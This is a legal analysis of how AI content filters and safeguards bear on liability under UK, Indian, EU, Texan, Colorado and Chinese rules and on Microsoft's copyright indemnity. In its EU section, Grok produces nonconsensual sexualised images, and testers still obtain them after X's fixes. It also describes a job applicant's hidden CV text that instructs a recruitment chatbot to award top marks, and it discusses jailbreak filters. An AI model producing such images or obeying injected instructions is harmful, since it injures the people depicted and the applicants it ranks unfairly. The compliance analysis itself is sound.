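Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises that proper quality control is also likely to include human review of content the tool did not detect, found through complaints, user reports or sampling. Without this review, a site would know how many of its matches were wrong but not how many abusive images it had missed.

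The code sets no minimum for precision or recall. The lawyer Graham Smith criticised this approach in a related proposal, which would have had platforms assess tools for detecting fraud and some other illegal behaviour. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Smith (2025) pointed out that Ofcom described an evaluation process without concrete parameters, while human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear and certain. The objection also applies to "appropriate balance", since a site can't know in advance which setting will satisfy Ofcom. But a numerical minimum would mean little unless Ofcom also specified the test used to measure it.

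*Codes of practice under section 41*, a schedule to the Act, bars Ofcom from recommending, in its codes, technology that analyses private communications. A company that cites its compliance with the code to claim the safe harbour may therefore have left all its users' private messages unchecked. The schedule also requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias a technology is before recommending it.

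Ofcom started enforcing the measure quickly. By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking removes the need for a filter in the UK but does not stop people abroad from seeing a British victim's picture.

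### The decisions of November 2026

Matching known images leaves new ones undetected. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. It also extends hash matching for known child abuse images to more services and recommends it for terrorist content. Other measures include banning users who share child abuse material and keeping illegal content out of children's recommendation feeds.

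These measures are not yet in force. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) told Parliament that either House had 40 days to object and that the measures would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issued them. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date.

For now, Ofcom has dropped its plan to recommend automated fraud detection. Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images, and that the new detection measure covers only what users share publicly. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more kinds of harm. This caution makes sense because a fraudulent advertisement can look exactly like an honest one, whereas child abuse images can usually be identified from the image alone.

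### Accuracy standards for accredited tools

Ofcom can also issue a Technology Notice, which orders a service to use a specific accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (Ofcom, 2026). For child abuse content, the notice can cover private communications. It can also require the service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology.

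Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company and hear its response, and be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate. It must consider, among other things, what the service already does to find and remove the content. A company that already has an effective filter can therefore argue against having to use another.

The product must also meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom sent its advice on these to the government on 8 May 2026. Under the draft in Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), developers submit evidence about technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The draft sets no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if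 it is missing or appears misleading.

The product needs at least 80% of the available points on performance metrics, 40% on every other objective and 60% in each of the four areas. The draft also requires an overall score of 60%, but this is redundant because the overall score is a weighted average of the four area scores.

The scoring is also more forgiving than it looks. If Ofcom asked five questions about performance metrics, a developer could score zero on one and still reach 80% with full marks on the other four, or 20 points out of 25. This percentage measures the quality of the evidence, not the share of illegal content the tool catches.

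Testing every product on the same material would have produced comparable error rates. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing. The social network X asked for products to be evaluated on its own platform. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) that it won't know at the accreditation stage which service will use a product. It will consider compatibility tests later, before it orders a particular service to use the product.

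Ofcom also turned down a suggestion from the company Cyacomb that it accredit hash matching in general. It will accredit individual products, so a vendor can't rely on a competitor's accreditation by using the same technique.

The standards came into force in September, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. Vendors will be tempted to advertise accreditation when they receive it, but the draft states that it does not mean Ofcom has approved a product or endorsed its use. A company that voluntarily buys an accredited filter gets no safe harbour from the accreditation, although it could show a court that it chose the product with some care.

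### Due diligence under India's rules

In India, section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 protects intermediaries, such as social networks and hosting companies, from liability for other people's content if they observe due diligence and follow the government's rules. The Intermediary Guidelines of 2021 list what due diligence involves, and under rule 7, an intermediary that fails to follow them loses the protection.

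India's 2021 rules require social networks with more than five million registered users in the country to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of certain content they have already removed. The networks must keep these tools under human oversight and evaluate them for accuracy, fairness, bias and effects on privacy. Evidence that a tool was running does not show that the network oversaw or evaluated it.

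Amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 added duties for synthetic content, meaning artificially created or altered audio, images and video that look or sound real. A service that lets people create such content must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", including automated tools, to stop users from making illegal content, including child abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people. Other synthetic content needs a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata showing where it came from.

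Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the upload if it is. A network that accepts every "no" would breach the duty to check, and so might one whose detector was no better than chance. The rules set no error rate, so courts will have to decide how accurate a detector must be.

A large network is deemed to have failed in its due diligence if it is shown to have "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that broke the rules. If "knowingly" also applies to the failure to act, a flag that no employee read may not be enough for the network to lose its immunity, whereas otherwise an ignored flag could be decisive. The first reading seems more natural, since under the second a network would be punished for not acting on content it had never noticed, even though the rule requires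 only reasonable measures.

The amendments also remove a reason not to filter. Section 79 protects certain intermediaries only if they do not select or modify what they transmit, so a platform might fear losing the protection if it removes content. The new rules clarify that a platform does not lose the protection by removing content in compliance with them, including with automated tools. Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act has a similar effect.

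An intermediary that relies on section 79 will normally have to show that it met the section's conditions. These include obeying a court order or government notice to remove content within a deadline that the 2026 rules cut from 36 hours to three. A platform that took a day to comply would fail this condition even if its filter logs were perfect.

### "Best efforts" in EU copyright law

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive applies to platforms that make money from organising and promoting large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users. If such a platform has no licence for a film or song that a user uploads, it is liable for the infringement unless it can prove three things:

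- It made best efforts to get a licence.
- It made best efforts, by high industry standards of professional diligence, to keep off the platform the specific works that rightholders had given it the information to identify.
- It quickly removed works after a sufficiently substantiated notice, and made best efforts to stop people uploading them again.

Rightholders must first give the platform the information needed to recognise their works. If a record label never does, it can't complain that the platform failed to block its songs in advance. Once it does, the platform has to prove that it made sufficient efforts to block them. The effort required depends on the platform's size and audience, the type of works, and the cost and availability of suitable tools. Services with a turnover below €10 million that have operated in the EU for less than three years have lighter duties.

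Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 that require preventive blocking, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering everything users upload, which would suppress lawful speech. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court found that large platforms would in practice have to use automatic recognition tools, since neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. It also found that this restricted freedom of expression.

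The court nevertheless upheld Article 17 because it read the article as ruling out the kind of filter that Poland feared. It held that a system that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would violate freedom of expression. Drawing that distinction is difficult because copyright infringement often depends on how someone uses a work. A recognition tool can detect eight seconds of a song in a video, but a match doesn't settle whether the use is legal, since the same eight seconds may be piracy in one video and parody, quotation or criticism in another.

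The court also compared the wording of two duties. Platforms must make "best efforts" to block infringing uploads, but under Article 17(7) their cooperation with rightholders must not result in the blocking of lawful ones. The court read the second duty as requiring a specific result. A platform therefore can't justify a filter that routinely removes parodies by showing that it also catches nearly every pirated film.

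The court added that platforms need not block content in advance if doing so would require them to independently assess its legality, considering the rightholder's information and any exceptions to copyright. This leaves preventive filters mainly for clear cases, such as an upload of a whole film. In other cases, users can complain about a wrongful removal, and a person must review the decision.

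No recognition tool meets a duty of result perfectly, so governments must choose which errors to prefer. Germany's law generally requires platforms to leave an upload online for the time being if it combines a short extract with other material. The extract must be less than half of the original work and no longer than 15 seconds of film or sound. Rightholders can complain about uploads left online under this rule. The rule is predictable because a filter can apply it mechanically, but it will leave up some infringing clips. A lawful parody with a 20-second extract also gets no automatic protection unless the user marks it as lawful.

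### Texas and Colorado: testing and risk frameworks

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to do certain harmful things, such as encouraging suicide or crime, unlawfully discriminating, or producing child abuse material. It does not require anyone to install a filter.

Its main defence protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

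- through feedback from a user, a developer or someone else
- through testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework

This defence depends on discovering a violation, so a filter pass does little to help a company. A company that tests its filter, finds that harmful requests get through and records the result is in a much better position than one that has only clean logs, however many. The defence therefore gives companies a reason to look for failures, when liability for what they know could otherwise discourage them from looking.

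The text ties the defence of complying with NIST's framework to discovering a violation through internal review, although many summaries treat compliance as a defence in its own right. A company that adopted the framework but never found its violation would therefore have a weaker claim. The framework is also a process for identifying, measuring and managing risks, so buying a filter would not amount to substantial compliance with it.

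Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the Act, and the state has to prove that the company had the prohibited intention. A company whose defence is that it discovered a violation would normally have to prove the discovery. The Act presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state disproves it, but this presumption matters less because liability depends mostly on intention. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties for violations that can't be corrected range from $80,000 to $200,000 each.

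Colorado's 2024 AI act concerned discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A company could have defended itself by proving that it had discovered and corrected a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent. Colorado would have required that compliance however the company found the violation, while Texas ties the framework only to internal review.

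Colorado has since replaced the act with a law that contains no such defence. A Colorado company that followed the framework expecting a safe harbour still has useful records, but a court will weigh them as ordinary evidence.

### Whether the protection binds an injured person

A rule that protects a company against a regulator may give it little protection against a private claimant. Suppose a woman's former partner posts intimate pictures of her on the British file-sharing site, which has followed Ofcom's codes. The law treats the site as having complied with its duties under the Online Safety Act, but she can still sue it on another legal basis, such as misuse of private information, if the facts support one.

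The codes may still influence her case. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains that a court must take a code into account if it is relevant and was in force at the time. The site could cite its compliance as evidence that it acted responsibly. If it had skipped the six-monthly reviews, her lawyers could cite that, but the omission alone would not make the site liable.

India's section 79 shields intermediaries from liability to private claimants, so someone defamed in a user's video can't recover from a platform that met the conditions. A platform that fails in due diligence under the rules loses this immunity, but the claimant still has to prove defamation. The immunity covers only third parties' information, so a company that generates a false video with its own model may struggle to claim it.

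Article 17 also applies to private copyright claims against a platform. If the platform proves that it made the required efforts, a record label can't win merely by showing that a video on the platform contained its song. The label can still sue the user who uploaded the video. The article gives the platform no defence to other kinds of claims, such as a singer's claim that the video defames her.

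The Texas defences apply to enforcement actions by the attorney general. They do not decide an ordinary negligence claim, although a company could offer the same test records as evidence of care. Colorado's 2024 act expressly limited its defences and presumptions to actions brought by the attorney general.

None of these protections would defeat a negligence claim from the customer who mixed bleach with limescale remover. The British codes don't cover the retailer's chatbot, India's rules on synthetic content don't cover written advice, and Article 17 concerns copyright. If the accident had happened in Texas, the retailer would probably not have violated TRAIGA, because it didn't intend to hurt anyone, but the customer's negligence claim wouldn't depend on intent.

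## Filters in the approval of AI systems for the market

Legislators can also make safeguards a condition of selling an AI system. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not offer an image generator in the European Union if people can easily use it to make fake nude images of a real person without that person's consent and the company has not taken adequate steps to prevent this. An authority can act before any victim sues.

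The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. Euronews (2026) notes that both points also apply to developers outside the EU who offer services to people in it.

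Nobody has to approve an image generator before launch under these rules. The provider judges its own safeguards, and an authority may later disagree.

### The Grok images

Apps that undress people in photographs had circulated for years, but the largest scandal involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 Grok gained the ability to edit pictures. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of nonconsensual sexualised images of women and girls that users made and shared on X. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that some of the images showed children. The European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened formal investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

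X's first response is an example of an inadequate safeguard. In January it restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but still let subscribers make the same ones. X later announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters tested Grok some weeks later and still obtained sexualised images, in some cases after telling it that the person had not agreed.

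The ban would not have covered everything Grok produced. Seck and Maier point out that many of the images showed women in bikinis, which do not necessarily reveal intimate parts. A filter built only to satisfy Article 5 could let those images through, however humiliating they were for the women in them.

### The provider's test

Suppose the retailer adds a feature that shows customers wearing the bathrobes it sells. Customers upload a photograph, and a vendor's image model generates the picture. Someone uploads a photograph of a colleague, asks for the robe to be open, and gets a realistic nude.

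To decide whether the vendor, as the provider, has broken the ban, an authority would first look at the system's intended purpose. If the system is meant for making the prohibited material, the provider may not sell it, and having a filter is no defence. This system is meant for selling bathrobes, so the authority would have to look beyond its intended purpose.

The authority would then ask whether the nude image was a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features. It was probably foreseeable, since a model that can redraw clothes may well be able to remove them, and the Grok scandal showed that people would ask for such images. It would be reproducible only if similar requests keep working, so a single image that nobody can obtain again would not be enough.

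The ban also applies only if the outcome is possible without significant technical modification. Koever explains that if someone downloads an open model and removes its protections, the result counts as a new system, and that person is responsible for it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had argued for this division of responsibility in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Typing a cleverly worded request is not a technical modification, so the vendor can't escape the ban by blaming customers who get past its filter that way.

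The safeguards matter only if the prohibited output is foreseeable. The vendor then complies with the law if it has "reasonable and adequate" technical measures and other safeguards that reliably prevent that output and correct misuse that the vendor observes or people report. Such output is usually foreseeable for a general-purpose image generator, so the legality of the whole product can depend on these safeguards.

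### When safeguards are adequate

Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, lists measures that a provider could take. The provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, write safe instructions for it, filter requests and outputs, restrict how people use the system, detect abuse, and set up a procedure for acting on reports. Filters are only one group of these measures. Paul, Weiss advises providers to prioritize filtering training data, classifying inputs and outputs, and moderating content.

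The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. A vendor that used the same filter as its leading competitors without ever testing it might match the state of the art, but it would struggle to show that the filter prevented the output or made it sufficiently unlikely. The court in *The T. J. Hooper* likewise held that common practice may not be careful enough, but here the vendor also needs evidence of results.

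Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, but the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Neither text sets a numerical threshold. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

Even an excellent filter may not be reliable in this sense. Suppose the vendor's filter stops 99% of attempts to undress someone, a higher rate than any filter in the comparisons above achieved on harmful responses. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one picture. If the vendor suspends an account after five attempts, that chance falls to about 5%, or more if the user can easily open another account. This difference comes from usage limits and abuse detection, which a vendor leaves out if it reports only its filter's catch rate.

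The duty to correct misuse continues after launch. If a customer reports that a certain phrase produces nudes, the vendor needs to block that phrase and close variations of it. Which corrections are reasonable depends on how the vendor distributes the system. A company that runs its model behind a website can change the filter within hours, but a developer that has released an open model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Training the model to refuse and keeping pornography out of its training data may matter more for open models, because anyone who runs a copy can switch off a separate filter.

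Testing the safeguards is awkward because the tester has to try to make material that the law prohibits. For nude images, volunteers can consent to the use of their photographs. For child abuse material, recital 13 refers to defences in national law and lists legitimate red-teaming (adversarial testing) among the activities they can cover. A vendor should check that such a defence exists in the country concerned before anyone runs the test.

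The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans. Companies therefore had to comply before final guidance existed.

### Consent checkboxes

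The ban covers only images made without consent, so the operators of nudifier sites, its obvious targets, can say that they serve people who want nude pictures of themselves. For systems intended to make intimate images, recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. They had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. A checkbox records only the uploader's claim, so it is very weak evidence that the person in the photograph agreed.

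Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image, to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected the image for its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

This is strong evidence that the sites don't screen out ordinary-looking portraits, but it doesn't quite prove a violation, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test image did not exist. A site could claim that it would have stopped a real photograph, though it is hard to see how it would have told the difference. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or a legally protected way to test the sites with real photographs donated for the purpose.

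Seck and Maier warn that verifying consent can endanger privacy, particularly for vulnerable groups such as sex workers. A site that demanded a passport from everyone in its pictures would hold a database linking names to nude images, and someone could steal it.

### Deployers and fines

The test for deployers is much narrower. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The retailer wanted to sell bathrobes, so it did not break the ban when a customer misused the feature, even if the vendor's safeguards were poor. Recital 12 also excludes accidental output.

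The retailer shouldn't rely on this too heavily. If it puts the feature on the market under its own name, it may count as a provider and face the full test. It could also face other claims, such as negligence, if it kept the feature running after complaints.

The customer who generated a fake nude image of a colleague may not be a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law can still apply. An EU directive will require every member state to criminalise making such images and publishing them, and Seck and Maier expect this to take effect in 2027.

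The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the limit is €70 million. The AI Act applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized companies, so a nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. Losing access to the EU market could be a more serious threat to such a business.

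National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can also complain to them or go to court. While the ban was still a proposal, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market.

### Is the standard too vague?

In March 2026, after Parliament and the national governments had each proposed a version of the ban, Seck and Maier objected that neither version specified which measures would be sufficient, so each provider could interpret "effectiveness" in its own way. They wanted lawmakers to require providers to explain how their safeguards worked and how effective they expected them to be, in enough detail for independent technologists to check.

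The final text addresses part of this objection. The recital now lists measures and ties adequacy to the state of the art and to demonstrable results. But Article 5 doesn't require providers to publish those results, and a company still can't tell from it whether stopping 99% of attempts is enough.

There are good reasons not to write a required catch rate into the law. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann observe that no developer can guarantee that users won't get round a safeguard, and argue that the law should not ban a system whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. A fixed rate might also become too lenient within a year or two as filters improve, whereas a "state of the art" standard becomes stricter without an amendment. And a provider under pressure to reach a very high rate might block medical images and art along with the abuse.

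A filter pass is harder to use as evidence without a number. A vendor with a 99% catch rate has a respectable argument, but it would also need to explain how it chose the test, how much effort a successful bypass took, and how quickly it fixed the bypasses it knew about.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale. One group of high-risk systems is used in sensitive areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The other group consists of AI systems that are themselves regulated products, such as some medical devices, or are safety components of such products.

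A chatbot that answers questions about limescale is unlikely to be high-risk. If the retailer also wants a chatbot that interviews job applicants and ranks them, the vendor of that chatbot will need a conformity assessment, because recruitment is a high-risk use.

In most sensitive areas, including recruitment, the vendor does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring plans, then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. An outside examiner, called a notified body, assesses a biometric system unless the vendor has fully applied the official technical standards and chooses to do the assessment itself. Regulated products follow the procedures in their product laws, which require a notified body for many medical devices. When a vendor says its recruitment chatbot "passed its conformity assessment", the vendor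 may therefore be the only party that assessed it.

The assessment covers several requirements, and a filter contributes something different to each.

The vendor has to start with risk management, which means identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A hate speech filter would stop the chatbot from insulting applicants. A more serious risk is that the chatbot ranks women lower than equally qualified men, which it could do in polite language that the filter would always pass. The vendor also has to test the system against measures and thresholds it chose in advance, so that it can't run the filter first and then decide that whatever miss rate it found was acceptable.

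The accuracy requirement concerns the system's actual task. The vendor must state the chatbot's accuracy in the instructions for use, which for a recruitment tool means how well it ranks applicants. A filter's miss rate doesn't measure this and belongs in the documentation on the risk that the filter reduces.

A filter can do more for robustness and cybersecurity. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a white CV telling the chatbot to give them top marks. An input filter trained to recognise hidden instructions could catch this. The vendor would still have to show what happens when the filter misses such an instruction, or when its server fails and returns an error.

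The Act also requires automatic logs and effective human oversight. Flags can help with both, for instance by sending a suspicious CV to a recruiter. But if the recruiter sees only a green tick or a red cross, with no explanation and no time to look further, the oversight is hardly effective.

When a vendor rents its filter from another company, Article 25 requires a written agreement under which the supplier provides the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. If the supplier won't disclose how it tested the filter, the vendor's own assessment has a gap. A later change to the filter can also require a new assessment if it substantially modifies a high-risk system.

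### Filters that are themselves high-risk

In some products the filter may itself be high-risk. The 2026 amendments define safety components to include those intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. For example, an app that advises diabetics on insulin doses might contain a classifier that blocks dangerous recommendations. If the app is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, the classifier closely fits the definition of a safety component. The classifier would then have to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements itself, so the manufacturer could not cite its presence alone as proof that the app was safe.

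A filter can also help a provider stay out of the high-risk category. Paul, Weiss reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a general clause in the terms of service forbidding high-risk uses won't be enough if the marketing or documentation suggests those uses. The provider must exclude them clearly and consistently in all its materials. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot would have better evidence that the chatbot wasn't meant for recruitment if it blocked requests to rank job applicants than if only the terms of service forbade them.

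### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act sets goals such as an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal lists it. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though this "presumption of conformity" can be rebutted.

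Compliance with a harmonised standard is potentially the most valuable evidence a provider can have. Suppose a standard prescribes how to test a chatbot against hidden instructions. If the recruitment vendor follows it, an authority that thinks the chatbot isn't robust would have to explain why, instead of waiting for the vendor to prove that it is. But the presumption covers only what the standard covers, so if the standard doesn't address discrimination between men and women, following it proves nothing on that point.

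Because the standards are late, the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Paul, Weiss points out that these dates will apply even if the standards aren't ready, in which case providers would have to show conformity without the presumption. Systems on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without an assessment until their design changes significantly.

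The first batch of standards covers only the requirements for high-risk systems, so it gives the vendor of the bathrobe feature no presumption of conformity, and the vendor has to defend its safeguards under Article 5 on their merits. Advertising a filter as "AI Act ready" does not give it the presumption either, because the presumption applies to systems that conform to a listed standard. An injured person can still make a product liability claim over a system that has the presumption.

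### China's numerical pass marks

China has set numerical requirements, which the EU avoided doing. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, contains basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Chinese rules require many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard describes how to test for that assessment.

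| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the items |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 answered |
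| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The last two rows work together, because a model that refused every question would get full marks on the dangerous ones but fail on the ordinary ones. The EU's ban has no comparable limit on excessive blocking.

A system can pass the answer test with one bad answer in ten. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so this rate doesn't apply to everyday prompts. Suppose a service answers a million prompts a month, and 1% of them are as provocative as the test questions. At the pass mark, those 10,000 prompts would produce 1,000 bad answers. If the model should refuse all 10,000, the 95% refusal mark would still allow it to answer 500.

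Chance also makes the limit slightly less strict than it looks. A system that would fail on 11% of all such questions still has about a one in six chance of passing when tested on a sample of 1,000.

In a training set of one billion items, 4% is 40 million. The stricter 98% mark would still allow 20 million, even if the software classified every item correctly. Whether that matters depends on the items, since 20 million rude jokes are a smaller problem than 20 million pictures of child abuse.

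People, keyword lists and classifiers all check the sampled answers. Any bad answers a classifier misses affect the score. If it misses 10% of bad answers, raises no false alarms and finds 100 bad ones in the sample, the sample actually contains about 111. People can expose this error by checking some of the answers, provided they don't simply accept the classifier's results.

The standard also defines bad content differently from European law. Its 31 categories of risk include discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights, but also content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. A high score may partly reflect how well a model avoids political subjects. A European court that saw such a score would need to know which questions the model had failed.

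Under China's approach, a provider knows what it has to achieve, and another tester can repeat the calculation. The standard specifies the minimum size of the question bank and the risks it must cover, which makes the percentages more meaningful than a catch rate alone. But the provider compiles its own questions, so two services with the same score may have taken tests of different difficulty. A provider can also train its model on questions very similar to those in the test.

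The same pass mark would be a poor fit for the EU's ban. If people made 10,000 attempts a month to undress someone with the bathrobe feature, a system that refused 95% of them would still produce 500 nude images. The vendor could show that it had met a national standard, but it would struggle to persuade the people in those images that its safeguards "reliably prevent" such material.

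## Filter conditions in contracts, indemnities and insurance

Providers have to work out for themselves which safeguards are adequate to satisfy the EU's ban. Microsoft, by contrast, tells its business customers which filters they must switch on, and in which mode, if they want its indemnity against copyright lawsuits. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages.

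### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

In June 2022 GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, agreed to indemnify users of its coding assistant against certain infringement claims. According to Proskauer's *OpenAI’s “Copyright Shield” Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-created Content* (2023), users had to turn on a filter that held back suggestions matching public code. Microsoft made a broader promise the next year in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* (Smith and Nowbar, 2023). It would defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants and pay any judgments or settlements, as long as they used the built-in filters. Microsoft soon extended this to Azure OpenAI, the service through which businesses build products on OpenAI's models.

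The commitment is for paying business customers. An early FAQ from Microsoft ruled out free and consumer products, and Microsoft also excludes early-access previews, which customers may not use in live products anyway. Under Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the general contract terms for its cloud products, Microsoft will defend a customer only if all of these conditions hold:

- The customer did not disable, evade or interfere with the filters or other safety systems while producing the disputed output.
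- The customer did not use the output in a way that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe someone's rights.
- The customer had sufficient rights to the material it fed into the model.
- The claim does not allege a trademark violation.
- If the product has adjustable safety systems, the customer took all the measures on a separate list that Microsoft publishes.

The last condition applies even to a customer that never changes the default settings, as the licensing consultancy SAMexpert points out in the August edition of its *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026). Microsoft can also change the list without changing the contract, though it usually gives existing customers six months to comply.

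The list has required two filters for Azure OpenAI since December 2023. One checks for output that matches existing text or code (protected material), and the other for prompts written to get round the model's rules (jailbreaks).

| Output | Protected material filter | Jailbreak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Must block | Must block |
| Code | May block or only annotate; if it annotates, the customer must comply with any licence it cites | Must block |
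| Images | Not required | Not required |

The text row applies to writing assistance and other open-ended writing. For every type of output, Microsoft requires the customer to instruct the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must also test its own product for copied material, deal with any significant copying that persists, and keep a report. A customer that asks Microsoft for a defence must prove it did all this.

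When Azure streams text with its asynchronous filter, the text can reach the reader before the check is complete. If the filter then flags a passage as protected text, Microsoft won't cover that passage, so a customer who chooses faster streaming takes on the risk for any text flagged late.

According to the June edition of SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), Microsoft last revised the list on 20 March 2026. A customer should therefore keep dated copies of the list and its own settings, because a lawsuit may be filed long after the output is generated.

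### A copyright claim against the retailer

Suppose the retailer uses Azure OpenAI to write cleaning guides for its website. One guide reproduces two pages of a household manual, and the manual's publisher sues.

If both filters were set to block and the retailer met the other conditions, Microsoft takes over the defence and pays any damages. The filter wrongly passed the guide, but the retailer keeps its protection because the condition concerns the filter's setting. The retailer could still lose that protection through its own conduct, for example if an employee pasted the two pages into the prompt and asked for a light rewrite, or if the retailer left the guide online after the publisher complained.

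If the retailer had switched off the protected material filter, Microsoft owes it no defence. Showing that the filter would have missed the passage anyway doesn't help, because the contract requires the filter to be on whether or not it would have made a difference. Switching it back on before the lawsuit doesn't help either, because the relevant time is when the model wrote the guide. The retailer may still beat the publisher in court, but it will have to pay its own lawyers. It may also have to defend Microsoft, because Microsoft's licensing agreements oblige customers to do so for some intellectual property claims, and the commitment removes that obligation only if the customer has met the conditions.

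Now suppose the filter was set to annotate. It flagged the guide, but nobody read the flag and the guide went online. Annotate mode doesn't meet the indemnity's condition for text, so the retailer would have lost the indemnity even if an editor had read every flag and rewritten every copied passage. Microsoft could also cite the ignored flag as a reason the retailer should have known about the copying, and the publisher could use the same log entry to argue that the infringement was wilful. In American law, wilfulness raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. An unread flag might not be enough to prove wilfulness, but the retailer would have to argue the point.

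The rule for code is different. If the retailer's developers generate part of the checkout page and the filter reports a match with a public project whose licence requires crediting its author, they can keep the indemnity by adding the credit, but they lose it if they ignore the citation. This distinction is sensible because much public code is free to use on conditions, whereas few publishers offer their books that way.

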